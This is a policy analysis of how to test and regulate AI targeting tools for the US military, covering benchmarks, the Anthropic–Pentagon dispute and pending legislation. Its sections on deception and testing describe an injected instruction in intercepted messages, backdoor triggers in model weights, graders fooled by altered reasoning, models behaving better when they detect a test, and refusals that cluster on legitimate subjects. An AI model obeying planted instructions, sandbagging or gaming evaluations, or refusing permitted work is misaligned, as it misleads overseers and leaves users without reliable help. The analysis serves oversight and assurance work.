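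These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are poor evidence about models in use in late 2026. Newer scores would not show whether a model is reliable enough for targeting either, because a targeting tool should work from documents that staff supply, not from memory. Another part of the benchmark is closer to military needs. It asked about things that do not exist, to see whether the models would describe them anyway. A model that describes an invented animal might also describe a non-existent enemy battalion, but testers would have to check that directly.

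### Unfamiliar conditions, secret data and deception

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it processes in use, such as the change of viewing angle that made the Air Force's missile-recognition program fail. Makers of driverless cars deal with it by declaring the conditions a car is meant to work in, such as weather, road type and speed, and sampling their tests from those conditions. Richard and colleagues suggest something similar for military agents but warn that a contested battlefield is much harder to specify. An enemy can also leave the declared conditions on purpose, for example by parking launchers inside barns. The assurance case therefore needs a rule for what staff should do when the tool is used in a situation nobody tested.

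Secrecy makes it harder to test for such differences. A developer whose staff have no clearance cannot train a model on classified drone video or include intercepted messages in a benchmark. It must use public substitutes, and someone with clearance must show that these resemble the real material. If the model later fails on a secret report, the user may be unable to send the developer the report needed to explain the failure.

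Clearance solves only part of this problem, because some of the data doesn't exist. In Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, Andrew Markoff, co-founder of the military AI company Smack Technologies, said that "there is no training set for World War Three". He was promoting his company, which offers its staff's combat experience as the remedy, but his point also applies to its models, which have to predict a future war from past ones.

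Deception works differently against language models than against image recognition, because a language model can treat a document it retrieves as instructions as well as information. An enemy who expects the United States to intercept a message could add a sentence telling any AI that reads it to ignore vehicles at a certain site. Software that checks only the message's format would let it through. If the model keeps a memory between sessions, the enemy's instruction could influence its work for weeks.

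Enemies may also interfere earlier, by corrupting the training data or a model that a supplier builds on. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, note that a model's weights can carry such a hidden weakness into the finished product. Ordinary accuracy tests may miss it, since the model can behave normally until an input contains the trigger the attacker chose. A commercial developer can test for known attacks, but military use requires evidence of how the system performs against an opponent who studies it and adapts.

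### Lost connections, refusals and updates

Defense One explains that the leading commercial models need a connection to a data centre. A unit whose links are jammed may get its answers late or not at all. A late answer can be worse than none, because a launcher's reported position may be an hour old when it arrives. The data centre can also be a target, and Iran has targeted an Amazon facility in Bahrain. A lost connection matters more to a forward unit with one radio than to a large headquarters with several secure links, so a test at the headquarters proves little about the unit.

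Developers train commercial models to refuse requests that could help someone cause harm, and they count those refusals as successes in their system cards. But a question about the weak points of a bridge may read the same whether it comes from a terrorist or a targeting cell. A refusal that counts as a success in a commercial test would be a failure if the targeting cell had asked the question.

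Staff can see a refusal and do the task by hand, whereas a confident error may go unnoticed. Refusals become dangerous, however, when they cluster around one subject. A model that refuses 1% of requests at random is a nuisance, but one that refuses every request about air defences could stall an operation, even if those requests are only 1% of the total. A buyer could check for such clusters by running a large set of past requests through each new version and sorting the refusals by subject.

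An update can invalidate any of these results, even if the supplier changes only the instructions, connected tools or safety filters and leaves the underlying model the same. Freezing the whole system keeps the evidence valid but means missing improvements and security fixes. If a developer releases a model every 12 weeks and a full military test takes eight, the approved version is the newest one for only four weeks in every 12.

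Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and regularly giving it a sample of the live system's inputs. If their outputs begin to differ, the live system has changed in a way that may require new tests. The difference does not show which output is right, so someone still has to check those cases against independent evidence.

### Agents that work in many steps

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight. Two months later, Richard and colleagues published a review of whether existing methods could fulfil such promises. They identified eight assumptions behind those methods and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

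Testers usually divide possible situations into classes and try a few examples from each. This works if the members of a class behave alike. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classes both as "reassign a unit" and tries only the first will learn nothing about the second, which could be disastrous.

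Agents also choose some of their own inputs. If an agent consults a different radar in bad weather and then performs worse, testers cannot easily tell whether the weather or the choice of radar caused the decline. An agent may also reorder its priorities partway through a task, and a sensible response to new intelligence can look the same as a misreading of the commander's intent.

Teams of agents add errors that no single agent makes. One agent might plan supplies, another strikes and a third intelligence collection. Each plan could be sound on its own but assume different positions for the same forces. The mistake would appear only when someone combined the plans, so testers have to examine the whole team, which is also hard. According to a study the researchers cite, the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between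 runs.

Many evaluators use a language model to grade long sequences of steps, but the grader also needs testing. Khalifa and colleagues, cited in the review, found that changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised such graders' false-positive rates by up to 90%. An enemy who can influence what an agent writes might therefore be able to influence its grade.

Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims. They could show that an agent is fit for one limited role, that evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, or that results vary between runs only within a measured range. Software can also enforce some limits directly, for example by blocking any nomination that lacks an image from the past 30 days. It could not enforce a ban on disproportionate strikes in the same way, because someone has to judge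 whether a strike is disproportionate.

The evidence for the paper's conclusions is mostly indirect. The researchers read public documents and interviewed about a dozen experts whom they knew personally, but did not test any agents. The paper shows what an assurance case for a military agent would have to explain, but does not measure how often such agents fail. It also does not cover ordinary image-recognition models, and classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps it describes.

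### Models that recognise a test

Unlike image-recognition software, language models may recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. It may have recognised more tests without saying so. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, the model's misbehaviour increased moderately in some cases.

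Suppose a model breaks a rule in 4% of tasks that it treats as real and in 0.5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of test cases as tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 1.9% (0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 4%), less than half the rate in real use. Running ten times as many cases would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 4%.

Military exercises may be especially easy to recognise as tests, because they often use fictional countries, tidy reports and a plot that builds towards one decision. Testers could make their cases more realistic by replaying material from past operations or inserting known cases into the everyday work queue. Comparing results from obvious and disguised tests would give a rough idea of how much recognition affects a particular model's results. A model could also mistake a real crisis for an exercise and propose something reckless.

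Sonnet 4.5 is an old model, and its figures may not hold for its successors. But there is no sign in later work that developers have solved the wider problem of testing. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which many frontier models broke constraints or acted deceptively when under pressure to achieve a result, and newer generations were not reliably safer. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes in July 2026. Neither example measures test recognition, but both are reasons for a buyer to check a developer's results before relying on them.

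### What Pentagon guidance asks a targeting programme to prove

Pentagon guidance covers some of these gaps much better than others. Lugo and Davis traced an imaginary programme called Targeting AI through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main process for buying software. The system combined camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and had to work where connections were poor. For comparison, they put a conventional flight-planning program through the same steps. They rated the guidance on each of five subjects as explicit, partial or absent.

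The guidance was explicit only on testing, and only if supplementary advice from the Pentagon's AI office is counted. A programme team that overlooked this advice could still plan tests suited to software with one correct output for each input. The guidance was partial on data, security and traceability, maintenance after deployment, and human oversight. It generally served the flight-planning program well on all five subjects, which suggests that the weaknesses are specific to AI.

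The gap in traceability would matter most after a strike on the wrong target. The guidance does not clearly require teams to record which data, training settings and model version went into each release. Without those records, investigators might be unable to tell whether the error resulted from a software attack, poisoned data or a fault in a model the supplier had obtained elsewhere. They might also struggle to restore a version known to work.

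The guidance also does not specify how much a model's performance may decline before someone has to retrain or re-approve it. Lugo and Davis warn that teams may treat a major model change as a routine software update. They found many general principles on human oversight but no fixed point, before development begins in earnest, at which a team must show that operators can override the system.

These ratings are one analyst's judgments about documents collected in November 2025, applied to a hypothetical programme, so they cannot show what real teams do. However, the Government Accountability Office surveyed ten real projects and found a similar weakness in monitoring.

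### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether Claude was fit for certain military uses and who had the right to decide. In January the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote Anthropic as saying that it did not believe current frontier models were reliable enough for such weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. It objected to surveillance because of citizens' rights, so improving the model would not remove that objection.

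Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said the department did not want mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons that work without human involvement. The two sides publicly described similar limits but disagreed about whether a supplier could impose them.

The Pentagon's case rests on control during an operation. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic called Palantir after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and asked whether the forces had used its models. Michael told reporters that the call made Pentagon leaders realise how dependent they were on a supplier that might cut off access. Thayer (2026) makes the same argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon. Thayer writes that a company may decline government business, but that it creates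 uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a tool on which missions depend.

At a court hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could simply not buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon had instead declared the company a supply chain risk, which also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

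Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made this designation under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the first designation, and the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". According to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, the judge considered the designation unlawful retaliation and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

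On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had shown Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible operation would violate its terms. The court found it reasonable to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations, and held that this law does not require the supplier to have hostile intent.

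The ruling is weak evidence about how reliable Claude is, because the judges decided whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, not how often the model fails. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court still thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory issue updates, which is true of most commercial suppliers.

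The Pentagon has also accepted a restriction from another supplier, OpenAI. The company's head of national security work said that its contract allows its models to run only in the cloud, so that nobody can build them directly into weapons or sensors. This has some of the same effect as the exclusion that Anthropic wanted. The main difference is that OpenAI's limit is technical and known in advance, whereas someone may have to interpret a contractual ban during an operation. Commanders can plan and test around a technical limit, but no test can show how a company will interpret its terms in a crisis.

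The opposite danger is that developers stop setting any limits. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that no company could promise safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This matters for reliability because developers often know most about where their models fail, and buyers will probably hear fewer warnings about unsafe uses if suppliers are penalised for giving them.

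On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, well beyond the two exclusions Anthropic described in February. An unnamed Anthropic official had earlier told Defense One that the company did not think it safe for the military to rely on its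 models in combat, which is closer to Michael's description. The two sides still disagree, at least in public, about what the restrictions cover.

### Testing by the buyer and models built for war

These gaps do not mean that the Pentagon should avoid commercial models. The models improve quickly, so a weakness found in one version may be gone in the next. They can also do things that a military laboratory would struggle to match, such as reading many languages and summarising thousands of reports. A system card proves little about targeting, but a buyer can supply the missing evidence itself.

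In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a shared testing system under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026), they wanted software that could test any supplier's model against government criteria, and new benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work. Proposals were due by 24 March.

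The request covers several of the gaps in the assurance case. The requested system must run on networks with no outside connection, so testers could use classified data without showing it to developers. It must simulate failing links, mount automated attacks on models and evaluate new versions as they appear. It must also compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, which could provide a human baseline that the Afghan misidentification figures lack.

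Buyer testing of this kind still depends on the quality of the test cases. If the answers in a secret benchmark come from the same outdated database as the tool's inputs, a model that labels a school a barracks will be marked correct. A fixed set of questions also becomes less useful as suppliers learn how to score well on it, which is presumably why the request includes resistance to gaming. A laboratory can only imitate the pressure on a military staff three weeks into a war. The system would make evidence much cheaper to collect, but somebody would still have to write the argument that connects it to a particular use.

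Others would replace the large commercial models with smaller ones built for war. Markoff says models like Claude cannot do the detailed calculations of time and space needed to coordinate aircraft, sensors and munitions. Jason Rathje of the AI company webAI says armed forces want control over the model, its data and the computers it runs on. Both sell alternatives, and Markoff's company had just raised $32 million from investors. Defense One's article includes no test in which their products did better than commercial models, though their claims about those models' weaknesses may be right.

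A critic of military AI, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, also argues that commercial models pose a greater safety and security threat than models built for military purposes, according to the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. A narrower model is easier to test because it does fewer tasks and can stay unchanged for longer. But it also needs its own training data and maintenance, and may be just as easy for an enemy to deceive.

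Sherman Williams, an investor in military AI companies, concedes that none of these companies will beat the leading models on reasoning benchmarks. He argues that a model 85% as capable is still better if it works at the front and the large one is unavailable. Suppose that a cloud model answers 95% of questions correctly but is available only 80% of the time, while a small model is always available and gets 85% as many right. Overall, the cloud model would correctly answer 76% of the questions and the small model about 81%.

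| Per 100 questions | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model | 76 | 4 | 20 |
| Small local model | 81 | 19 | 0 |

On these assumptions, the small model gives more right answers, as Williams says, but also almost five times as many wrong ones. A supply officer might still prefer the small model, because a rough estimate of fuel needs is often better than none. A targeting cell might prefer the cloud model, because its staff can use slower methods if they get no answer but may act on a wrong one.

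## The rules and standards already in force or before Congress

The law of war, Pentagon policy and acts of Congress determine whether a headquarters may use a targeting tool with an unmeasured error rate. Each rule's effect depends on whether it covers decision support or only weapons, whether it sets a threshold that a tester could measure, who checks compliance and who can grant a waiver. None of the main US rules, in force or proposed, sets a maximum error rate for target nominations.

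### What the law of war requires

The law of war applies to an attack whatever tools the attacker used to plan it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out its targeting rules most fully. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts its most basic targeting rules as customary law. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. The rule of precautions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is one of these, and to call off an attack if they learn that it is not.

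These rules therefore apply to Maven through the people who use it. A commander who strikes a building on software's recommendation has the same duties as one who found it on a paper map. Nobody can waive the rule of distinction. Commanders and their lawyers check compliance before a strike, and investigators sometimes check it afterwards.

What counts as feasible depends on the time and information available, so better software can make the duty more demanding. Palantir added checks to Maven after the Minab strike. If they work, a commander who has them can hardly argue that it was impractical to spot inconsistent intelligence. A force that never bought them could still make that argument, which gives it an incentive not to buy them.

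The protocol also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a school is in civilian use. The Pentagon's law of war manual, revised in July 2023, contains a similar presumption that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Neither text specifies how much doubt a confidence score of 70% leaves. At Minab, the outdated record indicated a military site, so the presumption would have helped only if somebody had questioned the record.

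Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law in some or all circumstances. Whether a recommendation tool needs such a review is disputed. The argument for review is that a tool that ranks buildings for attack can affect who dies as much as a missile's guidance does, and that striking from machine-ranked lists is arguably a new method of warfare. The argument against is that maps and databases also influence attacks, and lawyers could not review every one as a weapon. A workable compromise would be to review any tool that staff rely on to identify or rank targets, but not tools that only display information.

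The Pentagon reviews the legality of its weapons under its own directives, although Article 36 does not bind it. Maven releases no weapon, so it probably falls outside those directives. A review would also depend on the quality of its evidence. A lawyer reviewing a bomb can ask how far from the aim point it usually lands. To review a nomination tool, she would need its error rates for the region and sensors in question, updated after each significant change to the tool.

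Treaty talks are unlikely to settle the matter soon. In November 2026 the 128 countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" an accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to Banner & Backbone's *Banner Brief*. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text. The talks concern only autonomous weapons, so even a strict treaty might not cover Maven.

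### Pentagon policy on weapons and AI

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, but these generally do not need the senior review.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) reproduces the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which includes weapons that identify potential targets, cue them to operators and rank them. Maven does the same jobs, but the definition applies to weapon systems. The directive would therefore cover a recognition model in a missile's seeker, but probably not the same model on an analyst's screen.

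The directive requires realistic trials, including against possible enemy actions, to a "sufficient standard" given the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. It leaves whoever applies it to decide what is sufficient. One programme manager might accept 95% reliability, which would allow 50 times as many errors as the 99.9% another might require. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

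The Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI are broader and cover decision support, but are weaker because they come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the Government Accountability Office's October review, told KJZZ that a memo is "not a department instruction", although people who build the tools understood the tenets to be important. A project team therefore needs no waiver to depart from them. Her office recommended that the Pentagon define more clearly what its AI oversight body does and when it meets, and that it address the staff shortage.

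Contracts can bind suppliers more firmly. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes guidance issued in autumn 2026 to carry out a presidential order on "woke AI". The guidance directs buyers of language models to require "truth-seeking", meaning that models should prioritise factual accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Those requirements are useful for intelligence summaries, but the guidance sets no maximum error rate. A supplier also has 15 business days to respond to written notice of an output that appears to break the rules, and in those three weeks US forces would strike about 7,000 targets at the average pace of the Iran campaign.

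### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy for turning the Pentagon into an "'AI-first' warfighting force", as quoted by KJZZ. It sets a target of making new frontier models available within 30 days of their public release. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

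Some kinds of testing fit within the 30-day target. Software can run a new model through thousands of stored cases in a day, so 3,000 trials need not cause a delay. Exercises with trained reviewers, jammed links and an opponent who adapts take longer. If a full test takes eight weeks, as in the earlier example, a model could be in use for almost four weeks before the results arrive. The Pentagon could release new models for office work within the 30 days and withhold them from targeting until the longer tests are complete.

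The judgement about alignment compares two risks, and their balance depends on how the model is used. If a model makes a mistake in drafting a supply request, staff can correct it the same afternoon. For a model that ranks buildings to bomb, the balance depends on how often the model is wrong and how many of its errors reviewers catch, and the Pentagon has published neither figure. The phrase "imperfect alignment" describes every existing model, so it doesn't help to set a limit.

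The legal status of each safeguard matters because the board could waive a test required only by a memo or an instruction, but not one required by statute.

### Fewer people to do the checking

Carrying out a statute takes staff, and the Pentagon has halved the staff of its operational test office, as the Brennan Center states. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Congress has not yet settled that budget.

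The office oversees ships, aircraft and missiles as well as software. If it also had to examine all 378 of the Pentagon's reported uses of AI, each of its 46 staff would have about eight. Many of those uses are probably routine and need little attention, and the armed services run most tests themselves. But the office would still have to choose carefully which results to examine.

Congress put the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law in December 2022 to help the armed forces learn from civilian harm, but the law gives the centre little protection. In March 2025 the press reported that the Pentagon planned to close it. The Pentagon cannot do so unless Congress changes the law, but it can keep the centre open with hardly any staff. Cuts to civilian-harm staff before the Minab strike had much the same effect.

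### The British rules on dependable AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence has a rule that clearly covers decision support. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, applies to AI across the ministry, from office software to weapons, throughout a system's life. Its first part contains mandatory directions.

The publication puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The first four require people to consider the effects of AI on human beings, remain responsible for it, understand it well enough for their role, and reduce bias and harm. The fifth, reliability, requires systems to perform as expected within acceptable parameters. The ministry must keep reviewing and testing those parameters, especially when a system learns or moves to a new setting.

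If a British headquarters wanted the launcher-finding tool, its project team would have to decide what performance was acceptable, perhaps no more than 10 wrong nominations per 1,000 after review. It would then test the tool against that limit, and test it again before moving it from farmland to desert. The ministry sets no figure of its own, so a team could choose a lenient limit, but an auditor could still compare the results with it. The American phrase "sufficient standard" does not give an auditor a limit to check against.

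Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, and project teams must assess ethical risks. Making a named person responsible is better than issuing a memo that nobody has to enforce. But the officer works for the organisation that wants the tool and may face pressure to approve it.

Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, which also obliges it to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The publication is policy, so a future government could change it without going to Parliament. It sets out what the ministry requires of its teams, which may differ from what they do.

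### What Congress enacted for 2026

Congress sets defence policy mainly through the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal year 2026 became Public Law 119-60 (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026) reports that it contains nearly three times as many AI measures as the previous year's act. Four of these measures bear on the reliability of targeting tools, and separate cybersecurity rules address tampering.

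Section 1533, the most relevant, requires a team led by the Pentagon's AI office to create a standard framework for assessing, governing and approving AI models. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the framework applies to models the Pentagon already uses and must be accompanied by guidelines for buying future ones. It should cover the models inside Maven, whether or not Maven is classed as a weapon. If the framework includes error limits for particular uses, it could fill much of the gap that Directive 3000.09 leaves. However, the AI office also runs Maven, so it would be leading the team that writes the standard for its own system.

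Section 1535 requires a committee of senior officials to prepare policy for AI more advanced than any existing system. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* gives 1 April 2026 as the deadline for setting up the committee and 31 January 2027 for its report to Congress. The report must cover whether commanders can keep oversight of AI and override it through technical or other controls. The report is not yet due, and the committee is not required to test anything.

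Section 6603 establishes testing standards and benchmarks for publicly available models that intelligence agencies run on classified networks. It would clearly cover a language model that summarises reports at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but it is less clear whether it would cover the same model when a military command uses it to prepare targets. Section 224 provides for one or more defence AI research institutes, which could develop better tests but would not approve or reject a tool.

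### The Coons-Reed bill and its reliability threshold

In 2026 several members of Congress tried to write Pentagon policy into law. On 8 June, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee and Armed Services Committee respectively, introduced a bill that has come closer than any other proposal to setting a reliability threshold. Their announcement, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), links the bill to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist AI companies that insist on safeguards.

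The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) requires human operators to keep a way of disengaging or deactivating systems. A summary of the bill, Office of Senator Chris Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), promises a manual override until AI systems reach "a reliability threshold comparable to manned systems", but the bill itself sets no such threshold. The nearest thing to one is an exception for weapons that no operator continuously monitors.

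To use that exception, the defence secretary must find the weapon safer and more reliable for its intended use than alternatives that have passed review and have continuous human supervision. The secretary must then notify the congressional defence committees and wait 30 days. The exception does not apply if any committee objects. Courts may strike down that veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions by the vote of a single chamber.

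"Safer and more reliable" is a stricter requirement than "comparable", and testers could measure it, but they would need a lot of evidence. If a supervised weapon made a wrong engagement in 2% of cases and an unsupervised one in 1%, testers would need about 2,300 independent trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. The bill doesn't require this calculation, so the secretary could make the finding based on a handful of demonstrations. It also has no provision for cases where no supervised alternative has passed review.

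It is unclear whether the bill covers decision-support systems such as Maven. Its review requirements apply to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons, so they seem to include Maven. But its exceptions include autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that this exempts Maven, although that reading would also exempt many of the AI capabilities the bill expressly mentions.

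Even if the bill covers Maven, its risk categories suit weapons better than AI capabilities. A weapon goes in the higher category if its failure would pose a moderate or high risk to human life. An AI capability goes in that category if it uses certain private data or if its failure would severely affect the department's mission. Mistakenly nominating a school as a target might kill 100 children without affecting the mission much. The bill mentions civilian harm as a general reason for assigning categories, so Congress could fix this gap by adding civilian harm to the test for AI capabilities.

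The under secretary for research and engineering would verify each system before development and again before fielding. That official also supervises the AI office, so with Maven he would be checking a system he is responsible for. The operational test office would provide a more independent check. The bill would require it to ensure that each covered system works in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents, including systems the office would not normally oversee. This would greatly increase the workload of an office that the Pentagon has just halved.

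Verification under the bill would last three years and cover any "substantially similar" variant. A developer that releases a model every 12 weeks would produce 13 in that time. The bill requires monitoring, and appropriate tests when a system changes, but somebody would have to decide which changes matter. The under secretary could also temporarily waive an updated legal review for a capability deployed in a real conflict, when needs are urgent but mistakes kill people.

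### Other proposals before Congress

The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, covers target nomination most clearly. It classes AI that recommends targets for lethal operations as "high-consequence". An official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve such AI in writing before it is used in operations. The bill would also require a named person or chain of people to have the practical ability to pause or override the software, which is close to what human control means in practice.

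Before approval, the department would have to complete realistic testing "sufficient to assess" reliability, among other things. The clause sets no minimum result, so an official could approve a tool even if the test showed that 40% of its nominations were wrong. The official would have to record the tool's known limitations and ways of failing, and Congress would receive a summary of the tests 15 days before the first use of that category of AI. In extraordinary circumstances the notice could arrive up to 48 hours after deployment, by which point in the Iran campaign US forces had already struck the Minab school.

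Gillibrand's bill would also require suppliers of frontier models to report events such as poisoned training data within 72 hours and newly discovered deceptive behaviour within seven days. Such reports would help a buyer whose own tests cannot reveal everything the developer knows. The bill does not specifically list the nomination of a wrong target as a reportable event.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require systems to give operators enough information about their status and "decision logic" to oversee them, and to keep records of target data and operators' actions. After a strike like Minab, those records could show which database entry the staff used and what they checked. The requirement to explain decision logic is harder to meet, because a neural network has no readable rules. Gillibrand's version would require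 such information only "to the extent technically feasible".

Matching text before the U.S. Congress also provides for regular tests of whether operators can identify targets manually. Operators who keep that skill could more easily take over from a faulty tool.

Representative Valerie Foushee's proposed amendment mainly addresses loss of control. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would require the Pentagon to review the risks of advanced AI, including systems that recommend targets without appropriate human judgment. The Pentagon would also have to write criteria and a testing protocol for deciding which systems pose an unacceptable risk to human control, and it could not buy or use those systems. This comes closer than the other bills to letting a test result decide whether the Pentagon can buy or use a system.

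The amendment has problems of scope. It counts a system as advanced if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, or if it does well enough on certain benchmarks. Leading language models easily exceed the computing threshold, but a small image-recognition model that nominates targets might not. The amendment would also ban any advanced system that demonstrates the capability to resist shutdown or materially deceive its supervisors without authorisation. Many frontier models have acted deceptively in laboratory tests, so under a strict reading, the ban could cover most of the models the Pentagon now uses.

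Other bills deal mainly with the release of weapons. Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced one in July to ensure that people make the final decision on lethal force, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Maven's users could already say they comply, because a commander approves each strike. The Arms Control Association lists separate proposals on military AI by Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin.

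### What the House and Senate defence bills contain

These ideas are most likely to become law through the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. The Senate committee's draft largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association. The draft would write the review process of Directive 3000.09 into law while directing the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, so it has support beyond the Democrats who wrote it. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would forbid lethal force by AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the directive has long used without clearly defining it.

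Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) also lists a section on sourcing requirements for AI outputs. If these require analysts to show where an AI-generated claim came from, they would address the weakness that let a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship circulate as an ordinary intelligence report. Another section calls for a report on how far the Pentagon has carried out its instruction on civilian harm.

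The House addresses decision support more directly. Section 1513, summarised in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would make the Pentagon update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, to cover systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes language that specifically names target development and weaponeering (matching weapons to targets). Maven does both, so it would be hard to argue that the updated policies don't cover it.

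Section 1513 would require rules on approval, testing, human involvement and rapid revalidation, but would leave their content to the Pentagon. Section 1512 would create a framework for putting new models into use quickly. The two are compatible if the framework makes models pass the revalidation required by section 1513. If separate offices write the rules and the framework without coordinating, models may be put into use before they are revalidated.

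The House bill also includes the incident-reporting programme proposed by Jacobs, George Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran. *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a department-wide system for finding and fixing AI failures from development to operations, including failures in how people and machines work together. The Senate committee's version is a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses would be especially valuable, because a rejected target nomination can reveal the same fault as a wrong strike without anyone being killed.

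In both versions, reports would depend on somebody noticing a problem and being willing to record it. A unit that reports 20 errors may have worse software than one that reports two, or it may have more careful reviewers.

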